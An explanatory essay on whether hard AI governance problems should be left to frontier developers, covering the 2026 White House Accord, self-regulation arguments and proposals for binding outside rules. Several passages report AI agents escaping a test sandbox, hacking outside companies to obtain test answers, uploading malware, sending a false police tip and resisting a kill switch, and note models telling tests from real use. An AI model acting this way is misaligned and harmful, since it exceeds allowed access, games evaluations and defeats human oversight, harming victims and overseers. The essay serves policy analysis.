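# Whether Hard AI Governance Problems Should Be Left to AI Developers

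## What the problems are and what leaving them to developers would mean

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. AI governance is the work of deciding how such companies may build and release their models, who makes sure they follow the rules, and what happens when something goes wrong. Some of this work is engineering but much of it is not, and people disagree about how much of either kind the companies should do themselves. The disagreement matters in practice in the United States because federal policy since September 2026 has rested on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary commitment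 by six companies.

### Seven hard problems

Seven problems come up repeatedly. Three are mostly technical: keeping a capable model under control, testing it for dangerous abilities, and protecting it from theft. The other four are mostly institutional: limiting a race, verifying that rivals are holding back, paying for harm, and deciding how much risk the public should bear.

Control is the easiest problem to picture because it has already failed in public. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, without human direction. According to *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026), the models exploited a previously unknown security flaw and moved through OpenAI's internal systems until they reached the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging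 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that the intrusion came from an experiment.

A developer also has to find out what a model can do before releasing it. Sometimes the result is clear. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A test that finds no problem is harder to interpret, because what a model does in tests before release does not reliably predict what it does afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report*. They cite a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm. The warm models became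 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which makes it harder to certify a model based on its test results.

Another problem is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic's policy proposal *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists both foreign states and company insiders among the threats. Bengio and colleagues note that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, cannot be recalled, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. A thief would have the same freedom with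 a stolen model.

A single careful company could, in principle, handle the problems described so far by itself, but it cannot end a race alone. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging a slower pace of development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all agreed. President Trump dismissed the calls two days later. If the four executives mean what they say, they would all like to go slower than they are going, which is a strong sign of a race. Any of their companies could slow down on its own, but a developer that delays a release for more testing slows only itself and risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

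If the four did agree to hold back, each would want to know that the others were keeping their word. The evidence is inside the companies, where leading developers have systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Even a developer can miss what its own models have done. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to go through its records, and it found that its models had broken into three outside companies during tests. The earliest case dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). A competitor with no access to the records would presumably do worse. An agreement between rivals is an institution, but verifying one may take new tools, so the problem is partly technical as well. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a catalogue of research questions, includes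 the design of mechanisms for compliance and enforcement among the things that technical work could supply.

Deciding who should pay for harm can be difficult in practice. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model uploaded malware to a registry from which programmers download Python code. A security company downloaded it, and the malware stole the company's credentials. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to a misunderstanding with an outside firm, which had set up the test environments and wrongly given the models access to the internet. The developer, the contractor or both might owe the security company compensation. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether existing liability law can handle AI harms well, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and developers, application builders and users may all share responsibility.

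The last problem differs from the others in that no amount of engineering would solve it. In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that these would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They added safeguards and released the models. That may well have been the right decision, but the developers were deciding how small a chance of a very large harm is acceptable, on behalf of a great many people who took no part in the decision. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of February 2026 there was no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release.

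### Costs that fall on other people

Arguments about whether companies will solve such problems unprompted use the economic terms "external cost" and "internalise". An external cost is harm from an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it. For example, a bar owner profits from live music while the people in the flats upstairs lose sleep. If a court makes the owner compensate the neighbours, or the owner moves into the flat above the stage, the owner internalises the cost. This means the owner now bears it and so has a reason to prevent it, for instance by paying for soundproofing.

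Or suppose that all the bars on the street agree to stop the music at eleven and to fine any bar that plays on. This is self-regulation, in which an industry or company sets and enforces its own rules without legal force. It may work quite well, because the bars know their trade and can act faster than the city council. But the bars chose eleven because it suited them, without asking the neighbours, who might have preferred ten.

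The July 2026 break-in harmed Hugging Face, but it also had consequences for OpenAI, which had to investigate, fix flaws and face a good deal of bad press. Similarly, a noisy bar disturbs its neighbours but also loses customers who dislike noise. Companies nearly always bear part of the harm they cause. People dispute how large that part is, and whether it is large enough to make companies guard against harms that are rare, enormous or hard to trace.

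### Four tasks in one phrase

The neighbours in the example could be happy to let the bars choose the soundproofing and still object to the hour. "Leaving it to developers" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can refer to four things: finding the method, setting the acceptable level of risk, checking the result, and having the power to stop. OpenAI's hacking test involved all four.

Somebody had to work out how to seal the sandbox and what to monitor, and hardly anyone but OpenAI's engineers knows the company's network and models. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* describes a technical deficit in government, where officials lack this proprietary knowledge and so struggle to turn a broad public demand such as "make AI safe" into requirements an engineer could follow.

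Somebody also had to decide what risk of escape was acceptable for the test to go ahead. OpenAI had turned off the models' normal safety restrictions to see how well they could hack. That made the test more informative but an escape more dangerous, and Hugging Face had no say in that tradeoff. Hadfield and Freedman treat choices of this kind as questions about values. They object that leaving regulation to industry lets private companies choose values for everybody else, which they regard as a democratic deficit that technical skill cannot fix.

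OpenAI (2026) announced afterwards that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, on a third-party assessment of how the models had behaved. This is much better than a company assessing itself. But where no rule requires an audit, the company decides whether to have one and who conducts it. Anthropic warns in its framework of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer seeks out the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

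The US government had used its power to stop a model a month earlier, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by disabling them for everybody, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a way around one safeguard, and objected that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks later, a reversal that Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats as part of a volatile pattern. In the same month, the government used a gentler version of this power when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers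 at the administration's request, according to Newsday (2026). The government could stop Anthropic's models, but the two sides had no agreed level of risk by which to judge the order, so a dispute was likely.

Someone could consistently want developers to do the first of these tasks and none of the rest. In the hacking test, they might want OpenAI's engineers to design the sandbox, because the engineers know the most about it, but want a legislature to decide how much risk of escape is tolerable, because outsiders are harmed when the sandbox fails. They might also want an inspector whom OpenAI neither picked nor pays, and an agency with the power to call off the test, because the company would lose time to a rival by stopping. Expertise is the reason to trust the developer with the method, but expertise about sandboxes doesn't give anyone a special claim to decide what Hugging Face should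 have to put up with.

Some people who hold this view run AI companies. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft. Under its proposal, developers would keep building the models, but a qualified third party would have to test each one for four specific dangers, and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), together with a coalition of other organisations, made the case to the US Senate in much angrier terms, writing that the labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". It asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits, which would leave the engineering to developers.

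The separation is not complete, though. A legislature could require by law that no more than one test in a million end in an escape. At present nobody could show whether a developer had met that limit, because computer scientists cannot yet give the robust, quantifiable assurance that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide. The limit would therefore constrain developers very little until someone found a way to measure the risk. Whoever invents the measurements gains some influence over the level of risk allowed, and for now that is often the developers.

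### Who does what under each position

Most positions in the debate differ in how they assign the four tasks. The position most favourable to developers assigns them all four. President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although even the Accord commits its signatories to bring in an outside auditor. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the Accord in many ways as a path toward a standard for self-regulation.

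Hadfield and Freedman want the government to define the results that matter, for example on biological risk or child safety, and to license several private, independent verification organisations to certify whether developers meet the standard. These organisations, rather than the developers, would design and run the tests. The government could withdraw the licence of any organisation that proved misleading or lost its independence.

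An outcome rule is simpler. The law sets the result, as it does with emissions levels or accident rates, and leaves the method to the company. It needs no licensed verifiers, since a regulator or a court can check compliance, but it often takes effect only after something has gone wrong. Prior government approval instead puts the decision before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares, would forbid the release of an advanced model until the government had approved it.

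Real proposals mix these. Amodei would accept either a government agency or authorised private bodies as the tester, and the FRONTIER Act, in the form that its sponsors introduced in July 2026, combines licensed private assessors with a power for the commerce secretary to suspend development. In their pure forms the four positions divide the work like this:

| Position | Finds the method | Sets the acceptable risk | Checks the result | Can stop a model |
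|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | Developer | Developer | Developer, or an auditor of its choice | Developer |
| Private checks under public rules | Developer for the safeguards, licensed verifier for the tests | Government | Licensed private verifier | Government, if it makes certification a condition of sale |
| Outcome rules | Developer | Government | Regulator or court, often after release | Regulator or court, once the developer misses the required result |
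| Prior government approval | Developer, within what the agency will accept | Government | Agency, or testers it trusts | Agency, by withholding approval |

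## The case for leaving the problems to developers

Supporters of self-regulation argue that developers know the most about AI, can change their own rules quickly and have a great deal to lose from a disaster, while governments are slow and short of experts. They rarely claim that AI companies are unusually virtuous. Many also argue that the United States should not hold its companies back while China is trying to catch up. Leung (2019), in the talk *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, made all of these arguments except the one about China. Jade Leung, then a governance researcher at Oxford, gave the talk in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. It is an early statement of the case and still one of the clearest.

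### Developers know the most

Leung said that most major AI breakthroughs had come from private companies, privately funded non-profits or academic labs with close ties to industry. People there see results as they come in, so they can tell sooner than anybody else which dangers are plausible and can fit the rules to those dangers.

Since then, more of the expertise has moved inside AI companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined OpenAI in June 2026. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) reports Ball's argument that nobody can see the frontier of AI without "going in", and that decisions made privately inside the companies will matter more than most people realise. Several economists and philosophers have left universities for Google DeepMind and Anthropic's in-house institute. Pay is probably part of the attraction, since an entry-level research economist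 at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in these fields. Hashim finds the trend worrying and compares it to officials moving back and forth between an agency and the industry it regulates, whose incentives may shift too subtly for anyone to notice.

The argument depends on developers knowing how their systems fail and on outsiders being unable to find out. The first claim is mostly true, with some exceptions, such as the three break-ins that Anthropic overlooked. The second is weaker, because much of outsiders' ignorance comes from lack of access. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the broadcaster KSL, that the company was committed to embedding external assessors. There would be little point in embedding them if only employees could understand the models.

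### Models change faster than statutes

Legislators write statutes for current technology, which then changes. Leung thought this made legislation a poor main tool for governing AI. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, makes the same case, drawing on Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University. Gavoor writes that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline", and that regulators therefore cycle between doing too much and doing too little. A company, by contrast, can revise its own safety rules in a week.

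Leung's best example came from biotechnology, where companies that make DNA to order began, on their own initiative, to screen orders for customers who might want to do harm. The US government adopted the practice as policy a couple of years after most American firms had taken it up. She also cited encryption, where IBM and others did the early work on strong protocols that later became American standards. Both cases support letting developers act first, but neither gives a reason for the state to stay out afterwards.

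Nobody disputes that the models change quickly. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks", as KSL reports. But he drew the opposite conclusion from those who would leave the problems to developers, and called the Accord "no substitute for hard law". The speed argument needs evidence that companies' safety rules keep pace with their models, and that a law must contain technical detail that goes out of date. A statute that named a particular test would become outdated, but one that required a result, or let an agency update the standards, would last longer.

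Some parts of government can also act quickly. The Commerce Department was fast, though perhaps erratic, in issuing and then reversing its June order against Anthropic's models. The argument that government is too slow is about statutes and applies much less to executive orders.

### A disaster would be bad for business

Leung assumed that companies care about profit and described three ways in which this could lead them to behave well. First, a company that ignores the harm it does invites clumsy regulation, so it may be more profitable to do what a sensible regulator would have asked for. Biotechnology firms, for example, lost money to blanket bans and export controls. Second, a company that offends the public loses customers and employees. She pointed to the backlash that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently faced over some of their AI work. Third, companies need working markets and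 stable societies, so they have a reason to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy either.

The sums involved have grown enormously since she spoke. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus for a stock market listing in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and Sam Altman said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and the owners of companies worth this much have a lot to lose if they lose that trust.

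A disaster would surely cost a developer money, but the argument works only if the company's expected loss is large enough, relative to the harm to everyone else and the rewards of getting ahead, to make it spend as much on safety as the public would want. Shareholders in a company valued at $1.4 trillion also cannot lose more than that amount, and a severe pandemic could cost the world far more.

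Leung acknowledged some of the difficulties. In the discussion after the talk, she said that some companies plausibly care a lot about such questions, while others do not and "can get away with it". Someone asked why anyone should trust companies with huge problems when they had not fixed biased algorithms. She answered that public pressure works only when it affects profits. She added that experts could not even agree on how to measure bias.

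The self-interest argument has a further, more recent weakness, because it relies partly on companies behaving well for fear of regulation. Gavoor, as City Journal quotes him, writes that they govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". In December 2025, President Trump signed an order to curb state AI laws, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. By early October 2026 he had ruled out federal AI regulation as well, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports. Congress could still act, so some of the threat remains. But a company that expects no regulation has no need to behave well to avoid it, so supporters of self-regulation who want to rule out binding rules are undermining one of their own best arguments.

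### Governments are badly equipped

Leung argued that states are poorly equipped to lead while the rules are still taking shape. She accepted the usual reasons for putting them in charge: they have a claim to legitimate authority that companies lack, only they can pass laws, and it is their job to provide what nobody else will. But a state's authority mostly ends at its border, whereas AI companies recruit and sell all over the world. States also lack technical staff, and without people who understand where AI is heading, she said, a government either clamps down early out of fear or does too little too late.

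Recent events in Washington give her argument some support. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as head of CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. When the White House held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, it had no defined standard for what would make a model safe to release. Hashim complained about this, although he was glad that the White House had acted at all. Gavoor also thinks that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies with less power to interpret and enforce the law.

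These are good reasons to think that the American government is poorly equipped today. But they justify letting developers lead only if the government cannot improve in time, and a resignation is weak evidence of that. Better pay and steadier leadership might fix a good deal, and officials have at least started to make improvements. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), an order that Trump signed in June gave the National Security Agency, the Treasury and other bodies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities.

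Leung's position was more modest than the title of her talk. She said companies should lead but are not sufficient, because they cannot legislate and monitoring compliance well often takes an independent organisation. She wanted a system that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable". When a questioner objected that AI labs are not democratic, she replied that one could plausibly trade away some democracy for faster and better-designed rules. She admitted she did not know what recourse the public would have if the labs chose badly.

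Leung later worked on governance at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which she co-wrote, called industry self-regulation an important first step but held that governments would have to intervene to create standards and ensure compliance. She may have changed her mind, or she may always have intended companies to lead only at the beginning. Her job at the institute also somewhat weakens the incapacity argument, because the institute is a state body that was able to hire people who understand the models.

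### Rivalry with China

The argument from China works even if developers are bad at governance, as long as slowing them down would be worse. FedScoop reports that Trump said "There's only going to be one winner here" when he signed the order against state laws, and that he expected the winner to be either the United States or China.

The argument has already changed policy. An early version of the June order would have asked developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. Tech Times, citing Semafor, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist David Sacks each called Trump the night or morning before the planned signing in May. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day window would slow American companies against Chinese ones. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired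 the president's council on science and technology. Trump cancelled the ceremony and later signed a version with a 30-day window. Between the cancellation and the signing, Sacks wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. OpenAI had supported the original draft, so the companies disagreed about how much delay was acceptable.

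Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the AI task force that Trump set up in October, has argued more broadly that slowing down at home would not stop adversaries from advancing. But MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* also reports that he wants developers to test their products before release and tell the government when something goes wrong, so he evidently does not think that every form of oversight would make the US lose the AI race to China.

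The argument works against oversight only if oversight noticeably slows American development and China is close enough to take advantage. A review before release delays sales, but the company can go on training its next model while officials examine the current one. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, alarmed Washington in July 2026 even though it trailed the best American models, according to Transformer. How close China is depends partly on chips. In leaked remarks reported in the same article, Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could give him only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. If he is right, American controls on chip exports probably matter more to the race than a review of one to three months.

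The argument is much stronger against a long pause in development, but it applies equally to a pause that developers choose themselves. Dario Amodei and three other chief executives said in September that they wanted roughly that kind of pause.

### The Accord

Trump responded to those calls, and to the summer's break-ins, with a White House lunch for technology executives. It took place on 29 September 2026, and several Cabinet members and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also attended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. Afterwards Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI (by then a division of SpaceX) and Huang for Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, two executives of the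 software company Palantir and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The agreement is 308 words long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of it. The signatories begin with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and in a way that earns public trust. Each company then makes four commitments, which the text calls layers:

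1. It will put in place robust internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. It will empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
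3. It will bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. It will designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and to see that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They said that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps whether or not anybody required them. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

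The text contained no dates, but the companies and the task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Under the White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company need only "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee by the same January date. No deadline applies to the auditors' work, which may be hard to begin because the auditors could be in place a month before the minimum standards are.

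### What the Accord leaves undefined

The most important gap is in the phrase "operating as intended", because the company decides what is intended. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak safeguard works as intended, and the company would have kept its commitment. Nobody has specified how strong the controls must be, or what test result should stop a release. Developers therefore keep three of the four governance tasks and share only the checking, with an auditor they hire. None of the four commitments addresses the race between companies or who pays for harm.

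A company may choose its own evaluator and decide whether to publish the findings, and it faces no stated penalty for breaking its promises, as Business Today's *Trump's AI push* points out. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the Associated Press that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden were more specific, with guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Companies had therefore already voluntarily promised more than this.

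It is also unclear who is responsible for detecting a breach. In early October, El Cronista could find nothing that gave the new task force a role in enforcing the pledge. A week later, Kupor said that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk. When the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies, the White House did not answer directly. But after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, the White House said that notifying the government and fixing the problem were "not optional", according to KSL, though it did not say which rule required them.

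### Supporters and their doubts

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and said it should give people more confidence in the labs' technology. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Huang had dismissed the other executives' fears as a "distraction", but he also said that labs should be accountable for any damage their rogue agents do, as Tom's Hardware reports. That accountability could mean legal liability, which the Accord leaves out.

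Investors also liked the policy, for reasons that had little to do with safety. At technology events in San Francisco in October, founders and funders said that a hands-off government would mean higher profits for companies building AI for defence and security, KSL reports. One speaker, Kyle Stanford of the data firm PitchBook, pointed to a planned $1 trillion in US defence spending, including $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI. The prospect of higher profits explains venture capitalists' support for the policy, but it is not evidence that developers will keep their models under control.

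Writing for the Cato Institute, Juan Londono offers the most careful defence. He argues that audits can catch faulty procedures before anyone gets hurt. He also thinks the Accord avoids the usual problems of licensing, because companies choose their auditors without a government licence. If something does go wrong, he expects audits to help courts too, since a judge could use what the auditors saw to decide whether the company was reckless or just unlucky.

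Londono also discusses whether the government could enforce the Accord without passing a law. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that breaks a public promise may face legal action even if it had no duty to make the promise. The idea is clever but works only for promises specific enough to break. A company that has no external auditor on 1 January 2027 has missed its deadline. It is harder to show a breach when a company promised "robust" controls, which are a matter of opinion, or said only that it aimed to hold a board meeting. The December dates have therefore made FTC enforcement more plausible than it was when Londono wrote in October, though mostly for the easier promises. The FTC would still have to find out about the breach, which the company does not have to publish.

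The FTC would also have to be willing to act. After the September lunch, it said it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force, which reports to the president. How strictly the FTC holds companies to the Accord may therefore depend a good deal on how the president feels about them at the time.

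Londono has a similar worry, because the Accord lists the companies' duties but does not limit the government's powers. Nobody knows whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action, or whether a bad one would bring a fine or something close to a ban, such as the export controls that the government used against Anthropic's models. He thinks that so much discretion is "ripe for abuse". He is also unsure what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to sign. Courts might come to treat the Accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, but that would take lawsuits and time. Smaller companies had no part in writing the rules, which may one day bind them.

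City Journal suggests addressing several of these problems by giving self-regulation some legal force. The industry would design a private body, and Congress would empower it to enforce its rules. Developers would still write the rules, but they would have to follow them. The model is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

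## The case for binding rules from outside

The City Journal proposal would let the industry write its own rules and have Congress enforce them. Supporters of outside rules think someone outside the industry should also write the rules, or at least decide how much risk they allow. Some have worked at AI companies, and one still runs an AI company. They mostly accept that developers know the most about AI, but they doubt that a company will reliably act on what it knows when doing so costs money.

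American law already sets a standard for some company promises. When a foreign investment might threaten national security, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) negotiates agreements with companies that by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A former CFIUS official applies this standard to the Accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers of control, and they used "will" only when promising to keep meeting. The official says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise.

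### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI once had a structure designed to resist commercial pressure. It began as a non-profit in 2015, and the non-profit's board stayed in charge when OpenAI created a business arm in 2019 to raise money. The board owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who had removed him, left the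 board.

In an article for The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments had to step in. They had joined OpenAI's board hoping that its structure could be a model for others, and they thought that if any company could govern itself, OpenAI could. They also warned governments to write the rules independently of the leading companies, which might otherwise use the rules to keep competitors out.

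Accounts differ on how far the crisis was about safety. Toner and McCauley said that Altman's conduct had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and safety procedures. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Either way, the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not sustain the dismissal, because the employees and the largest investor could take the work elsewhere. A regulator would have been in a stronger position, at least within its own country, because its rules would also have applied at Microsoft.

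In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints those directors. It received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, and the restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission when deciding about safety. A safety committee can also halt a release. These protections, which OpenAI gave to officials who could have challenged the plan in court, are better than a bare promise. But employees can still threaten to leave, and they have far more money at stake than they did in 2023.

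David Robinson, who has criticized the Accord, argued in an essay for The Atlantic that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", according to Business Today's *'Not nearly careful enough'*. The essay, published when he left OpenAI in October 2026, criticizes what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who build in enough redundancy that one broken part or one human error does not cause a disaster.

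Robinson is probably right that a statute cannot make engineers careful. But the industries he admires, nuclear power and aviation, also have regulators who can shut a reactor or ground an aircraft, so they are odd examples of a safety culture without law. His essay is better evidence that OpenAI's own safeguards are inadequate than that legislation would fix them.

### Why a company might ask to be bound

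Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was OpenAI's hacking test. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped during that test and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

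He did not propose to stop. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one would behave. Current models, he argued, are full of useful evidence, and an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this alone, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
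2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and the hardest would limit the overall pace of development, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* explains.

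The second step needs government partly because of antitrust law. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as an agreement to restrict output, which is what cartels do. An existing law gives some joint research partial protection.

Even a legal agreement would leave out any company that refused to sign. Amodei therefore called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Similarly, a bar owner who would like to close at eleven but stays open until two because the bar next door does could sensibly vote for a law that closes both at eleven. Staying open until the law passed would not make the owner a hypocrite.

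Anthropic's own conduct illustrates this. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible federal law. It would include the independent tests and government veto he proposed in June, and would require developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Developers would also have to wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic therefore accepts some delay on its own, but its voluntary wait, the only measure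 with figures for both versions, is less than a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to require.

Amodei still sees a role for voluntary action and has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves well pushes others to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for standards to spread without law. But he admits that the method works best for whoever is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the influence isn't worth the acceleration if even the best company's safety work is far from good enough. Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by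 large tech companies as "a complete solution".

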